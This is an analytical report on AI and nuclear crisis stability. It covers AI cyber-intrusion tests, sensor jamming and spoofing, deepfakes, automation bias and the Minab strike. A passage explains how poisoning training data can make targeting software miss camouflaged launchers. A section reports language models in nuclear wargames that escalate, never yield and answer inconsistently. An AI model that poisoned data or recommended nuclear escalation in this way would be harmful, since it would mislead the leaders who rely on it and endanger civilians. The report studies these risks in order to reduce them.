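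A government therefore seems unlikely to respond to the discovery of a spy by immediately using nuclear weapons. It seems more likely to disperse missiles or, as some of the wargame teams did, delegate launch authority, which would again make a false alarm more dangerous.

### What AI changes

AI has made network intrusion much cheaper and less dependent on expert hackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model soon did the same, and that the institute sees such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming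 and autonomy.

That network had no active defences, so neither model faced anyone trying to stop it. Before releasing its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. One way to reach this level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold each year. Some targets remain hard, however. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware but none of the "Elite" ones.

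None of these tests shows that AI can break into an isolated nuclear command system. The institute used a simulated company network, and a nuclear command network would be much harder to access remotely. Schneider thinks an attacker trying to reach American command centres would have to tap fibre-optic cables on US soil or get between the two ends of an encrypted radio or satellite link. AI might help to plan such an operation, but someone would still have to reach the cable. An insider or a doctored component can still carry malware into an isolated system. An intruder who got in that way would also have to stay hidden from defenders for months, which a test without defenders does not measure.

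The institute's results suggest that an intruder who gets inside a poorly monitored network may no longer need a large team of experts to take it over. This matters most for the connected systems around a nuclear force, such as those of its suppliers, maintenance depots and the conventional units that share its bases. An intruder could learn a good deal about the force's readiness from these systems without touching the launch system.

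If intrusion becomes easier, the number of possible culprits would also increase, which would make mistakes like the one in 1998 more likely. If AI cuts the preparation from months to days, governments could start new intrusions during a crisis. Investigators who date an intrusion to the week the crisis began would have more reason to think an attack is coming, even if the intruder only wanted to know whether the missile units had orders to move.

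## When one's own sensors are attacked, jammed or deceived

At the start of CSIS's Taiwan scenario, US ships report satellite navigation errors and several satellites stop sending images of the region. A commander would have to work out whether the equipment had failed or China was interfering with it, either to gain an advantage in a conventional battle or to hide the start of a nuclear attack.

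Operators can narrow this down with the checks below. Governments don't publish how long these checks take, so the times are rough estimates based on how the equipment works.

| Check | What it can show | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Look for launches with other satellites and radars | Whether missiles are in flight | About a minute by satellite, ten minutes or more by radar |
| Measure radio noise at the ground station | Whether someone is jamming the link | Seconds to minutes |
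| Try to reach the satellite from another station | Whether the fault is in the satellite or on the ground | Minutes, if another station has it in view |
| Compare a position signal with other navigation equipment | Whether the signal is false | Seconds for a sudden jump, hours for a slow drift |
| Check for a solar storm | Whether a natural cause could explain several failures | Minutes |
| Track the satellite by radar or telescope | Whether it has broken up, is tumbling or has another satellite close by | Minutes to hours |
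| Study the satellite's last data | Which part failed, and perhaps why | Hours to weeks |

The search for launches is the most urgent because it helps show whether a nuclear attack has begun. Losing one satellite is much less alarming if others cover the same area and detect no plumes. Finding the cause of a failure can take far longer than a missile's flight, so leaders may have to decide how to respond without knowing the cause.

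A missile attack on a high-orbit satellite should be fairly easy to recognise. Many warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up. A rocket usually takes about five hours to get there, and somebody would probably have detected its launch. There is no such warning of jamming, lasers, hacking or an attack by a hostile satellite that has been nearby for years.

Several failures at once are more suspicious than one. Suppose each of ten satellites has an unexplained outage on one day in 1,000. If the outages are independent, two or more will fall on the same day about once in 60 years. But a solar storm or a faulty software update could affect all ten, so operators have to rule those out before they treat the coincidence as evidence of an attack.

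### Conventional attacks on nuclear warning

Even when operators can confirm an attack, its purpose may be unclear. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes how this could happen with American early-warning satellites, which would detect a nuclear attack on the United States but also help missile defences shoot down conventional missiles. An adversary whose conventional missiles kept being intercepted would have good reason to attack those satellites, which would also weaken America's nuclear warning.

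In the Belfer Center's *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, Acton describes a hypothetical war in which Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are intercepting them. Russia attacks the American early-warning system so that more missiles will get through. Washington knows that the same system would help it intercept a small nuclear strike on the United States, and concludes that Russia is preparing one. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". Such an attack is plausible. CSIS cites Chinese experts who argued that China should consider acting against American warning satellites during a conventional war to help its missiles reach regional targets.

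The United States might also escalate even if it read the attack correctly. Its strategy aims to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by finding mobile missiles and intercepting any that the enemy fires. This depends on sensors, and if China began destroying them in a conventional war, American leaders might fear that they had to act soon or lose the ability to limit the damage. Acton calls this problem the "damage-limitation window". In a preface he added later, he says he doesn't think the United States could disarm China or Russia, but he worries that leaders may not fully understand this.

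American attacks on Chinese or Russian warning systems would carry a different risk, because the target might think its own missiles were next. Acton (2019) argues in *For Better or for Worse* that the danger grows if China plans to launch under attack, since such a plan depends on the sensors it would be losing. He also expects that deploying long-range conventional glide weapons would give the United States a reason to attack Russian and Chinese warning satellites, which may have had no part in conventional war before. Those satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect the weapons' launch.

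Acton thinks nuclear threats, or conventional strikes on anti-satellite weapons deep inside Russia or China, are more likely responses to any of this than nuclear use. Such strikes could still be very dangerous if the United States had been avoiding them to keep the war limited.

One remedy would be to give nuclear forces their own satellites and radars, though CSIS doubts that governments can do much to separate nuclear from conventional systems. Separation could also help an attacker. Suppose the United States had four satellites for nuclear warning and 20 for conventional war. An enemy fighting a conventional war would have little reason to attack the four, but an enemy planning a nuclear strike would know which four to destroy. If all 24 did both jobs, the enemy planning a nuclear strike would have to destroy most of them. Schneider warns that separate computer networks would also make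 attackers surer of what they were hitting.

Separation protects better against a misunderstanding, but mixing may protect better against a deliberate attempt to blind the United States. Acton accepts that dedicated systems and large numbers of simpler satellites both involve real trade-offs. A large constellation seems more promising, because losing a few satellites would neither help the enemy much nor leave a serious gap in warning.

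Kroenig and Massa (2021), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, doubt that dual-use systems are much of a problem. They argue that these systems have not caused nuclear escalation and may even strengthen stability. The first point was hard to assess at the time because hardly anyone had attacked a nuclear warning system during a war, but such attacks have since occurred.

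### Attacks on warning radars

On 22 or 23 May 2024 (accounts differ), Ukrainian drones hit the radar station at Armavir in southern Russia, which has two large early-warning radars. A few days later, drones reached another warning radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one radar at Armavir. The images showed signs of fire around the Orsk site but no damage to the radar.

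Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored their forces, drones and missiles. This is doubtful, because low-flying objects far from a radar are below its horizon. Acton (2024) calculates in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that the Armavir radar could observe only a small part of the war zone, including Crimea. It could probably detect some of the ballistic missiles that the United States had given Ukraine, but those missiles were already getting through Russian defenses. He sees no direct military benefit in attacking the Orsk radar.

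The radars mattered much more for nuclear warning. Those at Armavir have a range of some 6,000 kilometres and covered the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, according to RFE/RL. In Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia’s nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do*, Postol imagines an American submarine in the Indian Ocean firing a missile at Moscow on a fairly low path. The missile would arrive in 18 to 19 minutes, and Armavir would detect it after about six. Without Armavir, the radars near Moscow would detect it after eight or nine minutes and need another minute or two to confirm the track. Postol puts the time left for a decision at six or seven minutes. His figures allow seven to ten, though sending and carrying out an order would take some of that time.

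Postol and Acton disagree about how serious the loss was. Postol says the attack shut down both radars and that Russia's few warning satellites could not make up for them. Acton thinks the network had enough redundancy that its performance probably didn't suffer much. Both could be right, because a network can work well overall while giving a few minutes' less warning of missiles from one direction. The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* also raises the concern that less overlap between radars would make false alarms harder to dismiss.

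The United States officially told Ukraine that it was concerned. Russia said little. Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, speculated that Washington had known about the attacks or even directed them, and on 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response". Three days later Acton wrote that Moscow had said nothing, which was not quite true, and he suspected that embarrassment was the reason.

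No nuclear escalation followed, even though Russia's published doctrine allowed for nuclear use after a conventional attack on its nuclear command system. Nobody outside the Russian government knows how its leaders reasoned. Acton had thought nuclear use unlikely because it would be so disproportionate, and threats or a higher alert level more plausible. It probably helped that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with and that other Russian radars still worked. Washington's complaint to Kyiv may also have made it harder to believe that the Americans had ordered the attack.

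Acton asked how Americans would react if someone hit one of their own warning radars, and Iran's attacks in 2026 provided part of the answer. The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* reports that on the first day of the war Iran damaged a large American-made early-warning radar in Qatar, hitting at least one of its three arrays. In April, The Aviationist (2026) described pictures from the ground that suggested worse damage than satellite images had shown, though it was still unclear whether the radar worked. Iran also destroyed terminals for military satellite communications at the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain, according to The Space Review. The Trump administration had threatened in 2018 to consider nuclear weapons in response to attacks on nuclear warning and control systems, but the United States did not use them in response to these attacks.

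These cases partly support Kroenig and Massa. Two governments lost warning radars to conventional attacks, and neither responded with nuclear weapons. But neither attacker had nuclear weapons, so neither government had to wonder whether the attacker was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton's argument concerns attacks by one nuclear power on another. Russian contributors to the 2017 Carnegie Endowment study judged that their country could strike American warning radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska at the risk of escalation, but nobody has tested this judgment.

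### Jamming, dazzling, spoofing and poisoned data

An adversary can also interfere with a sensor without breaking it. Some methods block part of the sensor's data, while others make the data wrong but leave it looking complete.

| Method | How it works | What leaders see |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A strong radio signal drowns out a weaker one | Missing data, or no contact with forces that may be perfectly safe |
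| Dazzling | A laser overwhelms a satellite's optical sensor | Blank or washed-out images of the area around the laser |
| Spoofing | A false signal imitates a genuine one | A believable but wrong position, message or missile track |
| Data poisoning | Someone corrupts the examples from which an AI system learns | Normal results, except in the cases the attacker chose |

Jamming satellite navigation is easy because the signals are weak. A GPS satellite is about 20,000 kilometres away, and its antenna focuses the signal to roughly the strength an ordinary 500-watt transmitter would have at that distance. A one-watt jammer 20 kilometres away would be about 2,000 times stronger at the receiver. The victim can usually tell that something is wrong and can often locate the jammer from its signal. As CSIS points out, the effect ends when the jammer switches off. But a state that loses its warning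 for even a few minutes in a crisis may fear what is happening in that time.

Dazzling a satellite's sensor with a laser blinds it only while the laser is on, unless the beam is strong enough to burn the sensor. This can hide a missile base as the satellite passes over, but analysts can tell from the glare roughly where the laser is and that someone there has something to hide.

Spoofing is more dangerous to a leader who trusts the display. A ship can check its satellite position against an inertial navigation system, which tracks the ship's own movements and typically drifts by up to two kilometres an hour. If a false signal shifts the reported position by ten kilometres in ten minutes, the crew should notice at once. A shift of one kilometre an hour could pass for ordinary drift. Gradual spoofing could also lead a surveillance drone across a border while its operators believed it was on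 its permitted route. The adversary would see a deliberate violation, which the operators would deny in good faith.

Poisoning has to begin long before the crisis, while developers are collecting data to train their software. Suppose an attacker slips in pictures of missile launchers under a particular camouflage net, labelled as ordinary lorries. The software may learn that the net means "lorry". If developers then test it on 10,000 pictures without the net, it could score extremely well. In the crisis, it would miss every launcher under such a net, and leaders would think the garrison was quiet. An analyst might notice the mistake in the original images, so it is worth keeping them as well as the software's conclusions.

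There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned a nuclear warning system, but interference with satellites and alerts is well documented. Wan notes that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began with a cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network, probably aimed at the Ukrainian military's communications, and that other cyber operations in the war have set off false missile alarms.

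### Deepfakes and sudden escalation

A deepfake is a realistic picture, recording or video made or altered with AI. Dumbacher (2025) argues in the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* that America's nuclear warning systems are not ready for AI. According to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, her main fear is that automated early warning combined with convincing fakes could lead leaders to make a fatal mistake.

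A fake video could change how officials interpret an alarm from an infrared satellite, even though it cannot make the satellite detect a rocket plume. As the earlier calculation showed, how far to trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. A fake speech in which an enemy leader announced an attack could make officials think one far more likely. If they then received a false alarm, they would trust it far too much. Dumbacher's argument seems strongest on this point, which doesn't depend on the warning system being automated.

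Herbert Lin's three invented scenarios in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) show AI-made falsehoods contaminating intelligence and confusing the signals that nuclear powers send each other. In the same issue, Polina Sinovets discusses a real case. In October 2022 Russia accused Ukraine of preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Sinovets argues that this campaign, which included deepfakes, risked a war between NATO and Russia. However, Western governments rejected the accusation almost immediately, and international inspectors found no evidence for it.

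Cold War strategists often pictured escalation as a ladder, and Herman Kahn's version had 44 rungs, from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Hersman (2020) proposes a broader theory in which a crisis may now jump between distant rungs, as if through a wormhole, a hypothetical shortcut through space. A disinformation campaign meant as a safe alternative to fighting could suddenly threaten a government's survival or its control of nuclear weapons.

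Hersman describes several ways false stories could affect leaders' decisions in a crisis. A forgery might fool leaders long enough for them to act on it. Leaders who know a story is false might still act because the public believes it and demands a response. Or there may be so many conflicting stories that nobody can establish the facts in time. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Britain in 2018, researchers at King's College London counted 138 contradictory accounts in two Russian state outlets within four weeks. Corrections may not help much. Hersman cites a doctor whose false claim about a Syrian gas attack got 12,569 retweets and whose correction two days later got 43.

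The examples show that falsehoods spread and slow governments down, but none shows a jump to the nuclear level. Hersman's main case, the 2019 clash between India and Pakistan, even suggests in part that falsehoods can help end a crisis. India said it had shot down a Pakistani F-16, while American officials said they had counted Pakistan's F-16s and found none missing. Because each public could believe that its side had won, both governments could stop fighting without admitting defeat. Hersman recognises this but considers it a shaky basis for peace. She warns that the calm could collapse in the next crisis, and that each crisis may bring more disinformation than the last.

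### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The next major crisis began six years later, in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it called terrorist bases in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought with aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May.

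Both sides used drones on a large scale, though the numbers come from the two governments. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian ones. India's strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases were the most serious attacks for nuclear stability. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes these bases as likely to have nuclear-related roles.

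This was an example of entanglement. All of Pakistan's missiles may be able to carry nuclear warheads, according to a SIPRI assessment described in ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025), but outsiders aren't certain that every missile base has a nuclear role. Even if India meant to weaken Pakistan's conventional forces, Pakistan could have feared for its nuclear forces.

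There is much less evidence on cyber operations. Social media accounts claimed that a Pakistani cyberattack had shut down 70 percent of India's electricity grid, which the Indian government said was false. Hackers did attack websites on both sides, but no public evidence shows that they reached a warning or nuclear command system.

Disinformation is better documented. According to Wan, mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated material about captured territory and successful strikes on strategic targets. A rumour also spread that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear site in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. India's air force denied attacking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no leak.

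Claims about how close the conflict came to nuclear war need more caution. President Trump said the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict. In June 2025 Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, said the strikes and third-party disinformation had "risked" turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. ThePrint's headline strengthened this to "nearly sparked". A year later SIPRI's summary mentioned the strikes on the bases but added that both sides had taken steps to avoid escalation.

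The clearest nuclear signal came on 10 May, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no meeting had taken place. Pakistan may have been deliberately ambiguous, to alarm India or the United States without committing itself. There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan prepared nuclear weapons for use, or that a false report changed a military decision.

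The conflict also looks more like a fast climb up Kahn's ladder than a wormhole. A terrorist attack led to strikes on alleged terrorist bases, then drone attacks, and then strikes on military bases. Disinformation accompanied each step, but physical attacks seem to explain most of the escalation. The best-documented effect of the disinformation was to divert the forces' attention. India's chief of defence staff, cited by Wan, said countering fake news had taken up 15 percent of their time.

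## Using AI to combine and interpret the evidence

In a crisis like the one between India and Pakistan in May 2025, analysts may have thousands of satellite images, intercepted messages and drone videos, some of them false. AI can search and combine this material far faster than people can, but it can also make an answer based on weak evidence look more certain than it is. Militaries call such software a decision-support system because it sorts, interprets or recommends while a person makes the decision.

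### From a radar image to a recommendation

Suppose State A has radar images of a missile garrison in State B. Software has to detect objects outside the garrison and classify each one as a launcher or something else. It can then combine the results with other evidence, such as intercepted messages. More ambitious systems also predict what B intends and recommend a response.

| Step | What AI adds | Typical error | How an official could notice |
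|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | Searches far more images than people can | Misses a hidden launcher or marks a shadow as a vehicle | Ask to see the image, and ask which areas the satellite could not see |
| Classifying it | Sorts launchers from ordinary lorries in seconds | Labels a decoy as a launcher | Ask what else the object could be, and how the software did in tests with decoys |
| Combining sources | Links reports that separate teams hold | Counts one report twice or keeps an outdated label | Trace each item to its original source and date |
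| Predicting intent | Spots a combination of movements that differs from routine | Takes an exercise or a defensive move for preparations to attack | Ask for the best innocent explanation, and how many past cases the prediction draws on |
| Recommending action | Sets out options quickly | Leaves out waiting, or changes its advice when the wording changes | Ask which options are missing, and run the same facts through it again |

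Errors in early steps carry through to the end. Suppose the software gets each of the first three steps right 95 percent of the time, and predicts intent correctly 70 percent of the time when those steps are right. If the errors are independent, all four steps will be right about 60 percent of the time (0.95³ × 0.7), but a screen that displays only the last program's confidence would show 70 percent.

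Software's clearest advantage over people is in combining sources, but doing so can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose analysts put the chance that B is preparing an attack at 10 percent, and then receive a report that would be four times as likely if B were preparing one. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31 percent. A second independent report of the same strength raises the chance to 64 percent, and a third to 88 percent. But if all three reports came from one intercepted phone call that three agencies passed on, the right answer is still 31 percent. The software cannot correct for this unless somebody has recorded where each report came from.

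### Why intent is the hardest part

The lack of data on real nuclear attacks is an even bigger problem for predicting intent than for detecting launches. A program tested on 50 past crises between nuclear powers could score 100 percent by always answering "no attack", but it would then miss a real attack. Developers could instead train the program on the run-up to conventional wars, but a leader considering nuclear war might behave quite differently.

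Adversaries also learn what others are watching. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly exercised its forces near the Suez Canal, and when it prepared to attack that October, Israeli analysts thought it was holding another exercise. Software trained on those earlier exercises could easily have made the same mistake. A state can also fake the signs of an attack if it wants its opponent to back down.

B's leader may send the launchers out before deciding whether to fire them, and the decision may depend on what A does next. If A's software predicts an attack and A raises its alert level, B may respond by raising its own, which would make the prediction look right. A can more reasonably use software to estimate whether the launchers' movements are unusual, or whether more are likely to leave in the next day, because years of routine movements provide data for both.

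### The Soviet search for signs of an attack

Between 1981 and 1989, the Soviet KGB and East Germany's intelligence service looked for signs that the West was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. They called the effort Project RYaN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators. Many concerned offices in Washington, and one concerned the White House parking lot, presumably because a full lot at night would suggest that officials were working late on something serious.

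A list that long will almost always produce warnings. If each indicator had only a 5 percent chance of looking abnormal in a given month for some innocent reason, about 15 would look abnormal in an average month. An officer who reported those 15 accurately could still produce an alarming file.

The way the project was organised also gave KGB officers reasons to report signs of a threat. Hundreds of them worked on it, and Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog, reports that the KGB received money for 300 new positions. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow could then treat those reports as evidence for its own fears. East German notes of meetings with the KGB suggest that some officials doubted the "clear-headedness" of the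 whole project.

The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* cites a US presidential advisory board's description of a Soviet computer program, created in 1979, that weighed military, political and economic indicators to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the board found that the program partly shaped how Soviet leaders saw the balance of power. The numbers may have made the estimate look objective, but people had chosen the indicators and their weights.

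Historians disagree about how much danger RYaN caused. Many accounts give it a central role in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer and some Soviet officials reportedly feared it was cover for a real attack. In *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, Colom Piella (2024) reviews the East German files and concludes that these accounts are probably wrong. The best-known list, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), dates from a year after the exercise, so it is weak evidence of what officers were looking for at the time. The Soviet archives that might settle the matter remain closed.

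RYaN is better evidence of how an expectation of attack can sustain itself than of how close the world came to war. A modern system could reinforce a mistaken expectation much faster if its designers had it look only for signs of an attack. They should also have it look for signs that an attack is unlikely, such as leaders travelling abroad as planned, and report how many it finds.

### What happens when people get more information

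People would struggle to combine so many reports alone. In the command-task study that CSIS cites, Marusich and her colleagues (2016) had 24 people capture targets on a map. Each target came with one, five or nine reports of its location. Half the reports were right, and the rest were off by one square. Extra reports should have helped, because if one report placed the target at C7 and another at C9, the target had to be at C8.

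People took about 19 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21 seconds with five or nine, a difference that could be due to chance. An algorithm that combined the reports perfectly became much faster with more reports. The extra information was therefore useful, but people under time pressure could not use it.

In a second experiment, 28 pairs of students worked with one source that was right 90 percent of the time and another that was right 10 percent of the time. They took 11 seconds per target when the screen labelled the sources correctly, 13 seconds when it had no labels, and 17 seconds when the labels were swapped. The swapped labels clearly slowed them down, but the difference between correct labels and none could have been chance. An AI system that attaches wrong confidence scores to reports could therefore do more harm than one that attaches none.

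Letting both partners see everything did not make them faster either. On four-point scales, they rated their own situational awareness at 3.04 and their trust in each other at 3.42, compared with 3.32 and 3.76 for pairs who saw only what their roles required. The tasks were short and simple, and nobody was trying to deceive the players, so the exact numbers mean little for a nuclear crisis. But senior officials would have a harder task and would probably be working on less sleep.

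### Who trusts the machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people follow an AI system's advice. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. After answering, participants usually received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answers. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

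People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident in it and grow more careful as they learn more. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Following correct advice is not a mistake, so these rates measure reliance on AI more than automation bias. Only about 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there were few real experts at the top of the scale.

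The same experiment gave more encouraging results with future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, cadets followed the advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The rates were 3.9 and 9.0 percent across what appear to be all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the AI as thoroughly tested.

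Cadets rejected correct AI advice 44 percent of the time, and the public 45 percent. These figures probably overstate their distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but they report 516 rounds for cadets, close to the 524 expected if they had counted every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, four conditions out of nine). In many of those rounds, the cadet's first answer may already have been right, leaving nothing to change.

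It is also unclear how much of the difference came from military training, because the cadets were volunteers and took part three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. Both experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice. An operator who sees the software's label first has no earlier judgement to defend, so people may rely on AI more in a real command centre.

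### Sceptics and believers

According to CSIS, technology sceptics may dismiss a correct finding because nobody can explain how the software reached it, or because they would have to defend in public a decision they could not explain. "True believers" may accept a false finding because the system has performed well before, and CSIS cites research suggesting that this is more likely when the technology is unfamiliar.

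Rejecting correct information from automated systems and trusting faulty systems too much have both contributed to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame those accidents partly on an organisation that deferred to the automatic settings.

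In a nuclear crisis, distrusting a correct report and trusting a false one could lead to the same decision. If software correctly reports that B's launchers are still in their garrison, A's leaders might disbelieve it and send out their own missiles to protect them. They might give the same order if they believed a false report that B's launchers had left.

Telling officials to trust AI less would help those who trust it too much, but make matters worse among those who already trust it too little. Better software does not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more over-reliance errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Analysts could write down their own judgement before they see the software's, as participants did in the experiments. If the two disagreed, somebody would have to explain why.

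### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could soon write many of the summaries that officials read. But most public tests in this field have the models recommend what a leader should do rather than summarize evidence.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

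No model ever gave way or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Deadlines also made a big difference. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three open-ended games and lost all three that had a time limit. Payne's games always ended with a winner, 86 percent of them by knockout. That may have encouraged escalation more than a real crisis would, since real leaders can agree to stop without anyone winning.

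In August, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the decision-maker represented and asked each version of a question five times, with the answer options in random order, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

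The share of responses recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM). Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses. The models were also inconsistent, as this table for the escalation questions shows.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear and some not |
|---|---|---|
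| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 percent | 17 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 percent | 42 percent |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49 percent | 17 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72 percent | 13 percent |
| GLM-4.7 | 31 percent | 34 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 percent | 21 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36 percent | 20 percent |
| Qwen3-235B | 37 percent | 27 percent |

Gemini gave the steadiest answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent. Across all the models, nuclear threats or use were recommended 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some countries' real policies rely more on nuclear threats.

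They also had no human answers for comparison, so they could not tell whether the models were more aggressive than officials would be. The format left out normal options such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all subjects, models mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions.

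Neither study covers the newest models. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon as the three strongest, and they might behave differently.

These results are fairly weak evidence of how well a model would summarise intelligence. How aggressively a model plays a leader may not predict whether its summaries leave out something important. The inconsistency is more worrying, because a model that gives different advice when it sees the same facts again may also emphasise different facts in its summaries. The differences between countries raise a similar concern, because a model that associates North Korea with nuclear threats might describe an ambiguous North Korean move in more alarming words than an identical American one. Nobody has shown that either problem occurs when models summarise intelligence.

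Researchers could test how accurately AI models summarize intelligence by giving them sets of invented reports that contain contradictions, repeated sources and a dissenting view, then counting what each summary drops or makes up. They could then ask officials to make decisions from either the summaries or the original reports, to see whether the summaries change what officials choose.

### The school in Minab

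The war against Iran provides a real case of AI-assisted analysis that relied on bad data. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. By late September, the Pentagon had not released its report and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

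The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Palantir's Maven Smart System therefore listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

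Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

None of this establishes that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that people made the final decisions. The public accounts also don't show whether Maven's AI ranked the site as a target or people did so with its help.

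Other failures mattered too. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. The Pentagon had cut many of the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, though it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

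In this case the warning existed but never reached the people who needed it, so the main failure was in combining sources. Software designed to combine them might have helped. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and it has reportedly caught some anomalies.

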